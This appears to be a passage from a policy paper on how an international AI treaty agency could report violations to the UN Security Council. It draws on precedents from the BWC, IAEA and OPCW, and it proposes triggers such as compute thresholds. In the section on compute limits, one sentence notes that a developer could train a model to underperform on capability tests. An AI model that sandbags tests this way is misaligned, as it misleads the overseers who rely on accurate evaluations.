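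The rule is a compromise from 1945. The United States and Britain wanted Council members to give up their vote in any dispute they were party to, even when the Council was considering enforcement. The Soviet Union opposed any such limit on the veto. They settled on the present rule, which does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII.

Council members followed the rule in about a dozen instances between 1946 and 1960. In 1947, for example, Britain abstained on two proposals about its dispute with Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel. Since 1960 the only abstaining member to cite the rule has been the United States, which in 1978 claimed only to be acting in the rule's spirit. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea that used the language of Chapter VI and expressly mentioned a dispute, and the Council accepted the veto.

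The rule is easy to avoid because of its wording. A state can argue that the matter is a "situation" rather than a dispute, that it is not itself a party to the dispute, or that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which of its members are parties to it. A permanent member would probably claim that it can veto this preliminary decision too, an argument known as the double veto. The Council has never put the question to a formal vote. The other permanent members have little reason to force one, because they could be the next to lose their vote.

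The rule is neglected but still law. Governments have kept invoking it, including the five Nordic countries and Germany in 2023, so it is hard to argue that UN members have agreed to abandon it.

A treaty cannot change how the Council counts votes, but its drafters could make the rule harder to avoid:

- The treaty could provide that a complaint creates a dispute between the complaining state and the accused state. Since an agency's referral alone might count only as a situation, at least one state should adopt the agency's findings as its own complaint.
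- The complaint could ask only for an investigation under Article 34 and avoid calling the breach a threat to the peace.
- The parties could promise one another to abstain from any Council vote on investigating a complaint in which they are the accuser or the accused. If a permanent member broke this promise, its vote would still count in New York. But it would also have broken the AI treaty, and the agency could suspend its rights.

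A promise to abstain would be difficult to negotiate. During the Biological Weapons Convention talks, a proposal that the permanent members waive their veto on investigations failed. But the UN Charter already imposes the duty to abstain, so a state that refused to repeat it in an AI treaty would have to explain why.

Under these devices, a complaining state that sits on the Council would have to abstain too, which makes nine votes harder to reach. The devices may also conflict with a Council resolution that declares dangerous AI a threat to the peace in advance. An accused permanent member could cite that resolution to argue that any vote on its conduct belongs under Chapter VII, where the abstention rule does not apply.

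### Weighing the two routes

A state needs nobody's permission to complain, so it can act even when the agency's board does not refer a case. An accused government may have enough allies on the board to prevent a referral, or may pay enough of the budget to make other members cautious. A complaint can also be fast, and in Russia's case the Council voted nine days after the complaint was lodged. But Russia had a seat on the Council, and a state without one would have needed a member to press for a vote on its draft.

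The same freedom allows complaints in bad faith. Russia lost the vote but faced no penalty under the BWC, and Lentzos observes that nothing prevents it from filing again. False complaints can also discredit later ones, and Norway abstained partly to protect "future good-faith requests under article VI". More seriously, Albania, France and the United States feared that Russia was using its accusations as a pretext for a chemical or biological attack of its own.

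A right to complain is also more useful to some states than to others. Few governments could detect a hidden training run abroad, and those best placed to do so are probably the leading AI powers, which are rivals. If the United States accused China, or the reverse, the other Council members would, much as in 2022, have evidence from an interested party and no neutral body to assess it. Smaller states would depend on allies for intelligence and might hesitate to accuse a major trading partner.

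An agency can give every Council member the same technical report, prepared by people who have seen the site and heard the accused state's explanation. That should make it easier to persuade the elected members, whose votes decide whether a draft resolution gets the nine it needs. The evidence is indirect, but Kenya, Ghana and Mexico all wanted a competent or impartial body to assess Russia's claims. But inspections take time, a government can turn inspectors away, and the agency's board may decide not to act on their findings.

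For AI, keeping a true complaint from the Council is probably worse than letting a false one through. The Council can reject a false complaint, as it did in 2022, but a dangerous system may keep running while a friendly board postpones its decision. An AI treaty should therefore let states complain to the Council, but give them a better way to support their complaints than the BWC does.

### Combining the two routes

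The most promising combination gives each state the right to demand an inspection and requires the agency to report the result to the Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a party demand an inspection of another party's territory. Under an AI treaty, a state could submit its evidence to the agency's secretariat and identify the site and the suspected breach. The inspection would go ahead unless a large majority of the board voted to stop it. The secretariat would then send its report to all parties and to the Council, whatever the inspectors found and without a further vote. If the accused state refused entry, the secretariat would report the refusal.

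Under this design, a captured board could still decline to find non-compliance, but it could not keep the facts from the Council. A state acting in bad faith would risk a public report that contradicted it. If the BWC had worked this way in 2022, inspectors could have examined the pathogen collections in laboratories under Ukrainian control and told the Council whether the collections had a peaceful use. They would have had more trouble with the documents Russia said it had seized, because it would have been hard to verify how an occupying army had obtained or handled them.

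AI companies would worry that rivals might use such inspections to steal trade secrets or trained models. The treaty could keep the accusing state's officials off the inspection team and limit the report to whether the suspected breach took place. It could also charge the cost of a plainly abusive demand to the state that made it.

Some cases will be too urgent for a full inspection. A state could then go straight to the Council, but the secretariat would have to send a preliminary technical assessment before the Council voted. Even a short statement on whether the evidence was consistent with a prohibited training run would give the elected members an assessment that neither side had written. Requiring this assessment before the vote is the main change that Kazakhstan's biological proposal would need, since its agency would become involved only afterwards.

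Drafters might also want to filter out weak complaints by requiring several states to sign each one. A low number would not have stopped Russia, because seven other states joined it in stating after the Geneva meeting that its questions remained unresolved. A stricter rule, under which every signatory had to allege the breach itself, might have worked, because none of the seven had done so. But that rule would also make it harder for a small state to bring a true complaint against a powerful one.

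Zanders proposes barring states from supporting an Article VI complaint with evidence that an earlier formal meeting found inconclusive or insufficient. This would have blocked Russia's complaint, but it would be dangerous in a treaty whose meetings work by consensus, because the accused state could prevent agreement and then argue that the inconclusive result barred the evidence from the Council. An AI treaty could adopt a narrower rule that requires new evidence only if the agency's inspectors have examined the old evidence and rejected it.

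A state should also keep the right to complain directly if the agency misses its deadline for inspecting or reporting. Without that right, the accused state's allies could defeat the procedure by delaying it. The secretariat should then have to hand over whatever it has collected, so the complaint does not rest on the accuser's evidence alone.

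## Writing the trigger: lessons from the IAEA's Article XII.C

The referral trigger with the longest record is in Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, and on paper it leaves little to choice:

1. Inspectors report "any non-compliance" to the director-general.
2. The director-general "thereupon" passes the report to the board.
3. The board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred".
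4. The board "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Council and the General Assembly.

According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), the drafters wrote Article XII.C for projects in which the IAEA helped a member state, and governments only later read it as covering all safeguards agreements. By 2015 the secretariat had reported eight states to the board for violations, and the board had found six of them in non-compliance. Findlay concludes that no case followed the course set out in the Statute.

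Article V of the Statute contains an exemption worth copying. The General Conference, in which all members sit, must approve the IAEA's reports to the United Nations, except those made under Article XII.C. Without that exemption, a referral could wait months for the yearly conference, which could then send it back to the board.

### Where discretion enters

Neither the Statute nor any safeguards agreement defines "non-compliance". The secretariat's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement. If every violation counts, the board has to report even late paperwork to the Council, but limiting the term to serious violations would require someone to decide which ones are serious, and the Statute provides no test for that. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that non-compliance means a material breach, which is a violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose,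 because nothing less would merit the Council's attention. But the Statute requires inspectors to report "any" non-compliance, so on Carlson's reading they too would have to judge how serious a violation is.

In practice, IAEA staff start screening cases long before the board meets. Inspectors now report to the deputy director-general for safeguards, who decides whether a case is credible enough to go higher. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that most violations appear only in an annual safeguards report, if at all. He infers from past cases that the safeguards department sends the board a separate report if the state has made inspection impracticable, if nuclear material has gone, or may have gone, to weapons or an unknown use, or if there is any sign that the state intends to build weapons.

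Numerical thresholds have not removed the need for judgement. In North Korea, the amount of nuclear material that inspectors first found differed from the declared amount by 60 grams, below the IAEA's technical threshold of 100 grams for a "discrepancy". One inspector, Olli Heinonen, wanted to tell the director-general anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more undeclared material. Findlay reports that the staff did so after considerable debate.

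The director-general may first try to settle a matter privately with the government concerned, although the word "thereupon" seems to leave no time for that. He also chooses how to describe what the inspectors found. In 2003 the IAEA's lawyers told Mohamed ElBaradei, then director-general, that it was up to him if and when the board heard of a violation, and that he did not have to call it "non-compliance". The secretariat then avoided the term in its reports on Iran, Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria, according to Findlay.

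The board has the widest discretion, because its duty to report depends on its own finding. It nearly always asks for more information first. An accused state may vote if it has a seat on the board. Iraq did so in 1991, casting the only vote against the finding that it had broken its safeguards agreement. An AI treaty should bar a state from voting on its own case.

### When inspectors cannot be sure

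The IAEA has a second trigger for cases in which it cannot establish what happened. It appears in paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the model for the safeguards agreements that the NPT requires. The board may report a state to the Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Diversion means using nuclear material for a prohibited purpose. Before making this finding, the board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Under paragraph 18, the board can also demand that the state take any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification.

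The board used both paragraphs against North Korea in 1993. In February the board called access to two suspected sites essential and urgent. North Korea refused and announced in March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the board found the country in non-compliance, citing paragraph 19 as well as Article XII.C, without inspectors having to prove that North Korea had put plutonium into a weapon.

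Paragraph 19 uses "may" where the Statute uses "shall", and Findlay takes this as a sign of flexibility. Carlson argues instead that the negotiators expected proof of diversion to be unattainable and wrote "may" to confirm that the board could report on strong suspicion alone. On his reading, the board must still report non-compliance once it has found it. He relies mainly on American participants' 1984 review of the negotiations, because the IAEA's own records are not public. His account of the purpose is plausible, but drafters who want a duty should write "shall" rather than rely on readers consulting the negotiating history.

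The agency can report that it is unable to verify something without accusing anyone. In September 1981 the director-general told the board that the IAEA could no longer rule out diversion at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, but stressed that he was not reporting a breach. The Pakistani reactor had run on safeguarded Canadian fuel, but Pakistan had learned to make its own, which was not under safeguards. Both governments later accepted additional safeguards, and the board never had to make a finding or go to the Council. These reactors were under older agreements that had no paragraph 19, so the director-general had no specific trigger for his report.

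An AI agency could easily face Pakistan's situation. If it tracked computing power by registering exported chips, its count would become incomplete once a state began making its own chips.

The duty to notify the Council under Article III.B.4 is broader because it does not depend on a breach. Findlay suggests it could cover a breakdown of the inspection system, a state's withdrawal from the NPT to build weapons, or a case where suspicions are strong but there is no firm proof.

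### The board's findings

The table lists the six states that the board has found in non-compliance. Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| State | First finding | Vote | Report to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | 31–1–3 | Formal report of a breach on which the Council was already acting |
| Romania | June 1992 | No vote; the chair summed up the board's view | "For information purposes" |
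| North Korea | April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Sent within days, for the Council to act on; the board reported further non-compliance in 1994 and 2003 |
| Libya | March 2004 | Adopted without a vote | For information only |
| Iran | September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Postponed; the board voted 27–3–5 in February 2006 to report |
| Syria | June 2011 | 17–6–11 | For the Council to act on, but it took no action |

In the contested cases, support fell from 31 votes to 17. Findlay attributes this partly to a growing split between Western and non-aligned governments and partly to evidence that became more technical and ambiguous. The voting rule mattered more as support shrank, since the findings against Iran and Syria would both have failed under the OPCW's two-thirds rule.

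The size of a breach does not explain which cases went to the Council. Romania's case went there over about 100 milligrams of plutonium, separated in 1985 under a dictatorship that had since fallen. The new government had discovered the breach and requested the inspection itself. Hans Blix, then director-general, told the board that the safeguards system was not designed to detect such small amounts, but that states still had to observe their agreements scrupulously.

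The board was more lenient with South Korea in 2004. Inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had for years carried out undeclared experiments that produced small quantities of fissile material, which can fuel a bomb. Some officials also appeared to have tried to conceal the experiments. The board expressed concern but made no finding. It accepted the government's assurance that it had not known of the experiments, and gave weight to their having stopped and to the lack of any sign of a weapons plan. When inspectors reported comparable experiments in Egypt in 2005, the board again made no finding.

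Carlson attributes these failures to problems such as poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings. Goldschmidt (2009), a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, considers the two cases less worrying than others but still significant. Even Jenkins, who generally defends the board, thinks it would have done better to find South Korea in non-compliance and report it, because that would have set a low threshold for later cases. The board reported Romania's confession to the Council but not South Korea's experiments, probably because it was reluctant to embarrass a government still in office.

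### Iran, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. When ElBaradei visited in February 2003, Iran admitted that the Natanz site was a uranium enrichment plant. It claimed it did not yet have to declare the plant, because its arrangements with the IAEA required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors also confirmed that Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that such plants enrich, without declaring it.

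The United States wanted an immediate finding of non-compliance and pressed ElBaradei to use that term in his first written report, in June 2003. He wrote of "failures" instead because the inspectors were still at work. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. In October, Iran agreed with the three countries to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than a basic safeguards agreement.

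In November ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and had committed "breaches of its obligation to comply". The board used similar words in its resolution and did not report Iran to the Council. ElBaradei later wrote that he had not wanted to prejudice the board's decision. His lawyers saw no difference in meaning between a breach and non-compliance, but governments on both sides believed that "non-compliance" would oblige the board to report Iran.

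The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed uranium conversion, a step before enrichment. On 24 September the board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C. It added, in the language of Article III.B.4, that the case raised questions within the Council's competence. Both articles use "shall", but the board still did not report Iran. It chose to give Iran more time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

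The board could separate the finding from the report because Article XII.C sets no deadline. Jenkins notes that in every earlier case the report had followed within days. He explains the delay in Iran's case as a deliberate attempt to pressure Iran, which still had a chance to keep its case out of the Council.

In January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research at Natanz, and the board voted the following month to report Iran. The majority was five votes larger than in September. This suggests that waiting persuaded some governments, although the board's membership had changed in between.

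Iran responded to the referral by no longer applying its Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. The inspectors therefore lost some of their access just as the Council took up the case. An AI agency's treaty should include all the inspection rights the agency needs, so that a government would break the treaty if it withdrew any of them in response to a referral.

### Automatic reporting or the board's judgement

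The International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament argued in 2009 that the delay over Iran had put the IAEA's credibility at risk, and that the agency should confine itself essentially to technical criteria and leave politics to the Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that the word "shall" in Article XII.C makes reporting compulsory, but accepts that a further report may add little when the Council already knows about a case.

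A clearer trigger would also allow stronger consequences. Goldschmidt (2008) proposed a generic Council resolution to strengthen the IAEA's limited authority to inspect a state it has found in non-compliance. Such a resolution would not affect states in good standing, so it has to be clear what puts a state in non-compliance, as Goldschmidt points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. Governments are unlikely to accept automatic consequences if they can't tell in advance what would trigger them.

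Jenkins opposes a fixed definition. He thinks governments would probably never agree on one, and that a majority of the board could use it as an excuse not to report a dangerous violation that nobody had foreseen. A definition would also take away the board's freedom to delay a finding while diplomats negotiate. He would rather the board treat its past findings as something like case law. He finds that in the cases the board had reported by the time he wrote, it had never demanded proof of a plan to build weapons. It had acted on evidence of undeclared work related to fissile material, of concealment and of deliberate breaches, together with grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make weapons.

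Case law would be of little use to a new AI agency, which would have no past cases. Past decisions are also a poor guide when the body that made them did not explain them, and Jenkins concedes that the IAEA board does not give its reasons. An AI treaty could require the agency's board to publish its reasons whenever it makes a finding or declines to make one.

Handing the decision to the director-general would not make it neutral. In the weeks before the September 2005 vote, ElBaradei openly opposed a finding against Iran. Jenkins believes there would probably have been no finding if ElBaradei had made the decision.

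Findlay also doubts that any definition could settle the marginal cases, where conduct is suspicious but not damning. He is probably right about a finding of non-compliance, which requires judging how serious a breach was and whether the state meant it. But informing the Council that inspectors were turned away, or that a state failed to declare a data centre, requires much less judgement. Article XII.C makes the report depend on the finding, so a board that wants to spare a government the finding also keeps the facts from the Council.

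An AI treaty could separate reporting facts to the Council from finding a state in non-compliance. Certain listed facts would go to the Council for information, as the Romanian and Libyan cases did, unless two-thirds of the board voted to withhold them. The board would then decide by an ordinary vote whether the facts amounted to non-compliance and whether to ask the Council to act. Under such a rule, South Korea's experiments would have reached the Council without anyone calling South Korea a violator. Some governments would object that even a report for information damages their reputation, but the damage should lessen as such reports become routine.

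### Triggers for an AI agreement

The simplest trigger to draft is a list of breaches. It might include failing to declare a large data centre or training run, disabling a monitoring device, moving registered chips without notice, and continuing a training run after being ordered to stop. Inspectors could check declarations against chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. Seals and tamper-proof logs would show any interference with the equipment.

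States could game a list by staying just outside its wording, as Iran's argument about the 180-day rule shows. A government could build an enormous data centre and claim that it did not have to declare it until the chips were running. The duty to declare should therefore begin with the decision to build, as it does under the rule the IAEA adopted for new nuclear facilities. The list should also end with a general clause covering any other act that defeats the purpose of the treaty. That clause would cover Jenkins's unforeseen violation, though the board would have to judge what fell under it.

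Refusal of access is easier to establish than most breaches, because the agency can record when and where it asked to enter and what answer it received. The agency also does not have to prove what was inside. Carlson argues that a refusal that prevents the IAEA from doing its work is enough for a finding by itself. He accepts that a state may have a good reason to refuse, such as a major safety problem, but then expects it to make an honest effort to find another way to satisfy the inspectors.

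A government that wants to keep inspectors out will usually delay them, or invoke trade secrets or national security, rather than refuse outright. Blix, who led the UN inspections in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, recalled a television interviewer asking how much obstruction would justify a report to the Council. He replied that one flat tyre on an escort's car was an accident but two or three on the same trip might be serious, and when asked where he drew the line, he said "somewhere between one and two."

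Delay could be even more useful to a violator in AI, since an operator can stop a training run and delete its records while inspectors wait at the gate. The treaty should set a deadline for entry and treat a missed deadline as a refusal, whatever the excuse. If a site held real secrets, the state could propose another method before the deadline, such as letting inspectors examine the chips' usage logs without seeing the model. Accusers could also abuse this trigger by demanding access to a military site to provoke a refusal, so the agency should have to give a specific reason for each request.

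Inability to verify would cover cases in which a state let inspectors in but they still could not tell what had happened. Jenkins points out that the phrase in paragraph 19 could mean either that the state withheld cooperation or only that inspectors lack sufficient grounds to say that no diversion took place. The second meaning would be dangerously broad for AI, because hostile governments could use the trigger against almost any state. Inspectors can measure uranium, but a model's weights can be copied without leaving a gap in the inventory, so an agency might never be able to say that no prohibited training had occurred anywhere in a country.

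The treaty should tie this trigger to things inspectors can count. For example, the agency might report a state if more than a fixed share of its registered chips, or a fixed number of hours of their use, were unaccounted for. Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 aim to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". An AI agency could likewise report that a large amount of computing had gone to purposes unknown, without having to show that anyone had trained a prohibited model. Carlson warns that an unknown purpose should not count as proof of a prohibited one, and that the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. A state could use this protection to stall by offering one explanation after another, so the treaty should limit how long the agency has to wait for a satisfactory one.

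Whether a state has breached a threshold for training compute could depend on a disputed estimate, even though this looks like the most objective kind of trigger. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors could estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice, and the running time. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, the total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over the limit. If the state claimed that they had run at 35 per cent, the estimate would fall to 0.91 × 10²⁶, which is under the limit.

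Developers could also stay under the limit by splitting one training run into several, spreading it over sites in different countries, or starting from a model that someone else had trained. The treaty would have to count all the computing that went into a model, including earlier versions and later rounds of training, and specify how to count calculations done at lower numerical precision. Even then, better algorithms would allow developers to build equally capable systems with less computing, so a fixed limit would gradually stop covering the systems it was meant for. Testing what a model can do would address the danger more directly, but a developer could train the model to underperform on the tests.

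Compute is therefore better as a trigger for inspection than for immediate referral. Crossing the limit would oblige the state to open its records, and if it refused, the agency would report the refusal to the Council as a separate breach. The treaty could set a second, higher threshold for automatic reporting, perhaps at twice the limit, so that a dispute over a few percentage points of chip speed could not decide whether a case is reported. Some developers, however, would treat the higher threshold as the real limit.

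The trigger's numerical thresholds should be in an annex that the board can change. An amendment to the IAEA Statute takes effect only after two-thirds of all members accept it under their own constitutions, which would be far too slow for a compute threshold. But the Statute lets the board add new substances to its definition of "special fissionable material" without an amendment, and an AI treaty could give its board the same power over compute thresholds. The treaty should require a larger majority to raise a threshold than to lower one, so that a state close to the limit could not easily gather the votes to raise it.

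## Building steps before referral: the Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lets the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) take several milder steps before or alongside a referral to the Security Council. Syria is the main test of these steps. The OPCW used nearly all of them against the Syrian government between 2020 and 2023, after vetoes had kept the Council from imposing sanctions.

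### The steps in the convention

The process begins with the OPCW's staff. Under *Article VIII*, the secretariat must inform the Executive Council of any doubt about compliance that it could not resolve with the state concerned. Article VIII and *Article XII* then provide for four steps:

1. Request: the Executive Council consults the state and, where appropriate, asks it to put things right "within a specified time".
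2. Loss of rights: if the state misses the deadline, the conference of all member states may restrict or suspend its rights, on the Executive Council's recommendation.
3. Collective measures: if prohibited activities may seriously damage the "object and purpose" of the convention, the conference may recommend measures for member states to take together. They don't have to follow the recommendation.
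4. Referral: in cases of "particular gravity", the conference must bring the issue to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

Only the loss of a state's rights depends on an earlier step. The conference can recommend collective measures or refer a case to the Security Council without first setting a deadline or suspending the state's rights.

Under Article VIII.36, the Executive Council must also take cases of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and inform all member states at the same time. The conference normally meets only once a year. A third of the members can demand a special session, but the OPCW may take up to 30 days to convene it.

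Article VIII forbids the OPCW to deprive a state of its membership, so expulsion is not among the steps. This rule is sensible because an expelled government could argue that it no longer had to admit inspectors.

According to UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the CWC clearly divides responsibilities among the OPCW's organs. Its criteria for referring a case outside the OPCW, "gravity" and "urgency", are much less clear. "Gravity" could refer to the number of victims, the quantity of chemicals, the government's intent or how long the breach has lasted. A large hidden stockpile that has hurt nobody is grave on some of these readings but not on others. "Urgency" could mean that attacks are continuing, that evidence may disappear, or only that the conference will not meet soon. An attack that inspectors confirm three years later may be grave without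 being urgent.

An AI treaty could define "grave" and "urgent" by specific facts. A case might be grave if a state continues a prohibited training run after an order to stop, and urgent if the harm could become irreversible before the conference next meets. The release of a dangerous model's weights would be urgent under this test, because nobody can recall the copies.

The two bodies also count votes differently. The Executive Council's threshold of 28 votes is fixed, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The conference needs two-thirds of members "present and voting", which leaves abstentions out of the count.

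### From Ghouta to resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013 a chemical weapons attack killed civilians in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. A UN mission confirmed on 16 September that the weapons had been used on a relatively large scale, but it did not name the attacker. By then the United States was threatening air strikes. Syria joined the CWC to avert them, according to ClickOrlando's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote to keep Syria from getting poison gas materials* (2023). It submitted its accession on 14 September, the day the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical arsenal.

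Two bodies turned that framework into law on 27 September. In The Hague, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria seven days to supply further details of its weapons. Inspections had to begin by 1 October, and Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate the rest in the first half of 2014. If the director-general reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council would meet within 24 hours to consider using the urgent route. Any decision to use it would still have needed 28 votes.

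That evening all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for *Resolution 2118 (2013)*, which made the timetable binding on Syria. In the resolution, the Council also determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere is a threat to international peace and security. Before any later breach occurred, it had therefore already made the judgement that Article 39 of the UN Charter requires.

The Council then gave itself two sources of information about breaches. It said it was ready to consider promptly any report from the OPCW under Article VIII. It also asked the OPCW's director-general to report every month through the UN Secretary-General, and asked both of them to report non-compliance as needed. The Council could therefore learn of a breach even if the OPCW's members never voted to refer it.

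In paragraph 21, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter" if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons.

### Why the promise required another vote

Paragraph 21 was worded as a commitment but did not specify the measures, their targets, a starting date or who would decide that a breach had occurred, so states had nothing to implement. The Council could fill these gaps only with a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Paragraph 20, by contrast, required all states to stop their nationals from acquiring chemical weapons or related equipment from Syria, without any further Council decision.

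At the UN Security Council's *7038th meeting* (2013), Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the resolution on Syria's chemical weapons did not fall under Chapter VII and did not allow "any automatic use of coercive measures". He added that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". The US secretary of state, John Kerry, said at the same meeting that the Council "will impose measures" if Syria failed to comply. France's foreign minister expected the Council to judge Syria's commitment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013).

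The resolution bound Syria to disarm, despite Lavrov's point about Chapter VII. In the text, the Council recalled that UN members must carry out its decisions, and it used the word "decides" for Syria's main duties. However, no permanent member was obliged to vote for penalties if Syria failed to disarm.

The occasion to use paragraph 21 came in 2016, when the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism found the Syrian armed forces responsible for three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015. France, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored a draft resolution to impose sanctions. UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons* (2017) reported that it would have set up a sanctions committee and a panel of experts. An annex listed 21 Syrian individuals, companies and organisations. Security Council Report's *Syria* (2017) records that some countries objected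 to the timing, because peace talks were under way in Geneva, and that some also thought the committee, rather than the resolution, should name those to be sanctioned.

On 28 February 2017, nine Council members voted for the draft, Bolivia, China and Russia voted against it, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution*. The Chinese and Russian vetoes defeated it. Nine votes is the minimum for adoption, so the draft would have failed even without a veto if it had lost one supporter.

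Five weeks later, on 4 April, a sarin attack struck the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning the attack (Security Council Report, *S/PV.7922*), but this time China abstained.

Better drafting alone would not have made paragraph 21 effective. Lavrov's statement suggests that Russia would have vetoed a version with automatic penalties in 2013. The other members gave up those penalties and in return got unanimous support for binding inspections and the destruction of the weapons Syria declared. That was probably a good bargain, but Syria had little reason to fear the Council as long as Russia protected it.

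### What the OPCW did by its own majority

In 2018 the OPCW's members gave it the task of attributing chemical attacks, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017. By its account, aircraft dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the hospital's roof on 25 March. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused* notes that the OPCW's secretariat had never before formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons.

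The Executive Council responded on 9 July 2020 with a request under Article VIII.36. The request gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still held and the facilities behind the attacks, and to settle the open questions about its original declaration. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* counts 19 such questions. The decision needed 28 votes and received 29, with three against and nine abstentions. *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Masterson, 2020) describes it as the OPCW's most formal finding of a violation since the convention took effect in 1997.

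The July decision is better drafted than paragraph 21 because it named the event that would move the case forward, the person who would report it and the deadline. The director-general had to report within 100 days on whether Syria had completed all the measures asked of it. If he reported that it had not, the Executive Council would recommend that the conference act under Article XII.2 at its next session. He reported on 14 October, the 97th day, that Syria had completed none of the measures. The conference later relied on the July decision for the recommendation it needed and cited no further vote by the Executive Council.

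The conference still had to vote on the penalty, and in April 2021 it adopted the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). This decision suspended Syria's rights to vote in the conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in the OPCW. AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog votes to suspend Syria's rights* (2021) called the step unprecedented. Syria kept all its obligations under the convention and could still speak at meetings, as France stressed in a statement for 46 delegations published by the OPCW (2021).

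Syria ignored this too, and in November 2023 the director-general again reported that it had completed none of the measures. The conference then adopted a proposal from 48 countries, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023). It recommended that member states stop supplying Syria with listed chemical ingredients and with equipment that could serve both civilian and weapons production, and asked them to assist criminal investigations into the attacks. The director-general would report every year on known transfers to Syria of chemicals the convention controls.

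The table shows how each decision reached the Security Council. Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Decision | Legal basis | Vote | How it reached the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, Executive Council: 90-day request | Article VIII.36 | 29–3–9 | The UN Secretary-General forwarded the text |
| April 2021, conference: suspension of rights | Article XII.2 | 87–15–34 | The conference ordered a copy sent but cited no referral article |
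| November 2023, conference: collective measures and referral | Articles XII.3 and XII.4 | 69–10–45 | Formal referral under Article XII.4 |

Only the 2023 decision was plainly a referral. In it, the conference cited the "particular gravity" of the situation and urged the General Assembly and the Council to act. The July 2020 decision reached the Council within a week, in letters recorded by the United Nations (2020). But when the conference recounted that decision in 2021, it mentioned a request to Syria and a recommendation to the conference, but not the urgent route.

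Sending the Council a copy and making a referral look alike from outside. Both inform the Council, but a referral under Article XII.4 also conveys the judgement of the OPCW's members that the case is unusually serious. The AI agency's treaty should make this difference visible. It could require every referral to cite its article and state what the agency wants the Council to do.

The referral of Syria gave the Council little new information, because it had been receiving monthly reports on the country's chemical weapons since 2013. The Council imposed no sanctions between the referral and the fall of the Syrian government a year later.

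Both conference votes reached the required two-thirds only because abstentions did not count. In 2021, 87 of the 136 states that took part supported the suspension, or 64 per cent. The 2023 decision had the support of 69 out of 124, or 56 per cent. Many governments were evidently unwilling either to condemn Syria or to defend it, and an AI treaty that counted abstentions as votes against would let such governments block penalties.

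Syria was among the fifteen states that voted against its suspension, according to JURIST's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021). Iraq had also voted on its own case at the IAEA.

### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate with the OPCW. This exposed a problem with the 2021 decision, which would restore Syria's rights only after the director-general reported that Syria had completed every measure set in July 2020. The conference had written that condition for a government that was hiding weapons. The new government was willing to disclose them, but it first had to find out what its predecessor had hidden.

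In October 2025 the Executive Council adopted a proposal from Qatar to speed up the destruction of any remaining weapons in Syria, and encouraged the conference to revisit the suspension if progress continued. The conference did so on 28 November. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) lets the Executive Council decide when to restore Syria's rights, "taking into account any progress made". It did not restore them, so the suspension was still in force at the end of November 2025, almost a year after Assad's fall.

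The conference did not mention the 2023 recommendation on chemical transfers, which has no condition for ending it. An AI treaty should set a condition for ending every penalty. A strict condition makes sense while a government is resisting, because it stops that government from regaining its rights with a token gesture. But the governing board should be able to relax the condition if a new government opens its sites, and the treaty should specify the majority required. Otherwise a government that inherits a secret AI programme would have less reason to disclose it.

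### Penalties that need no second vote

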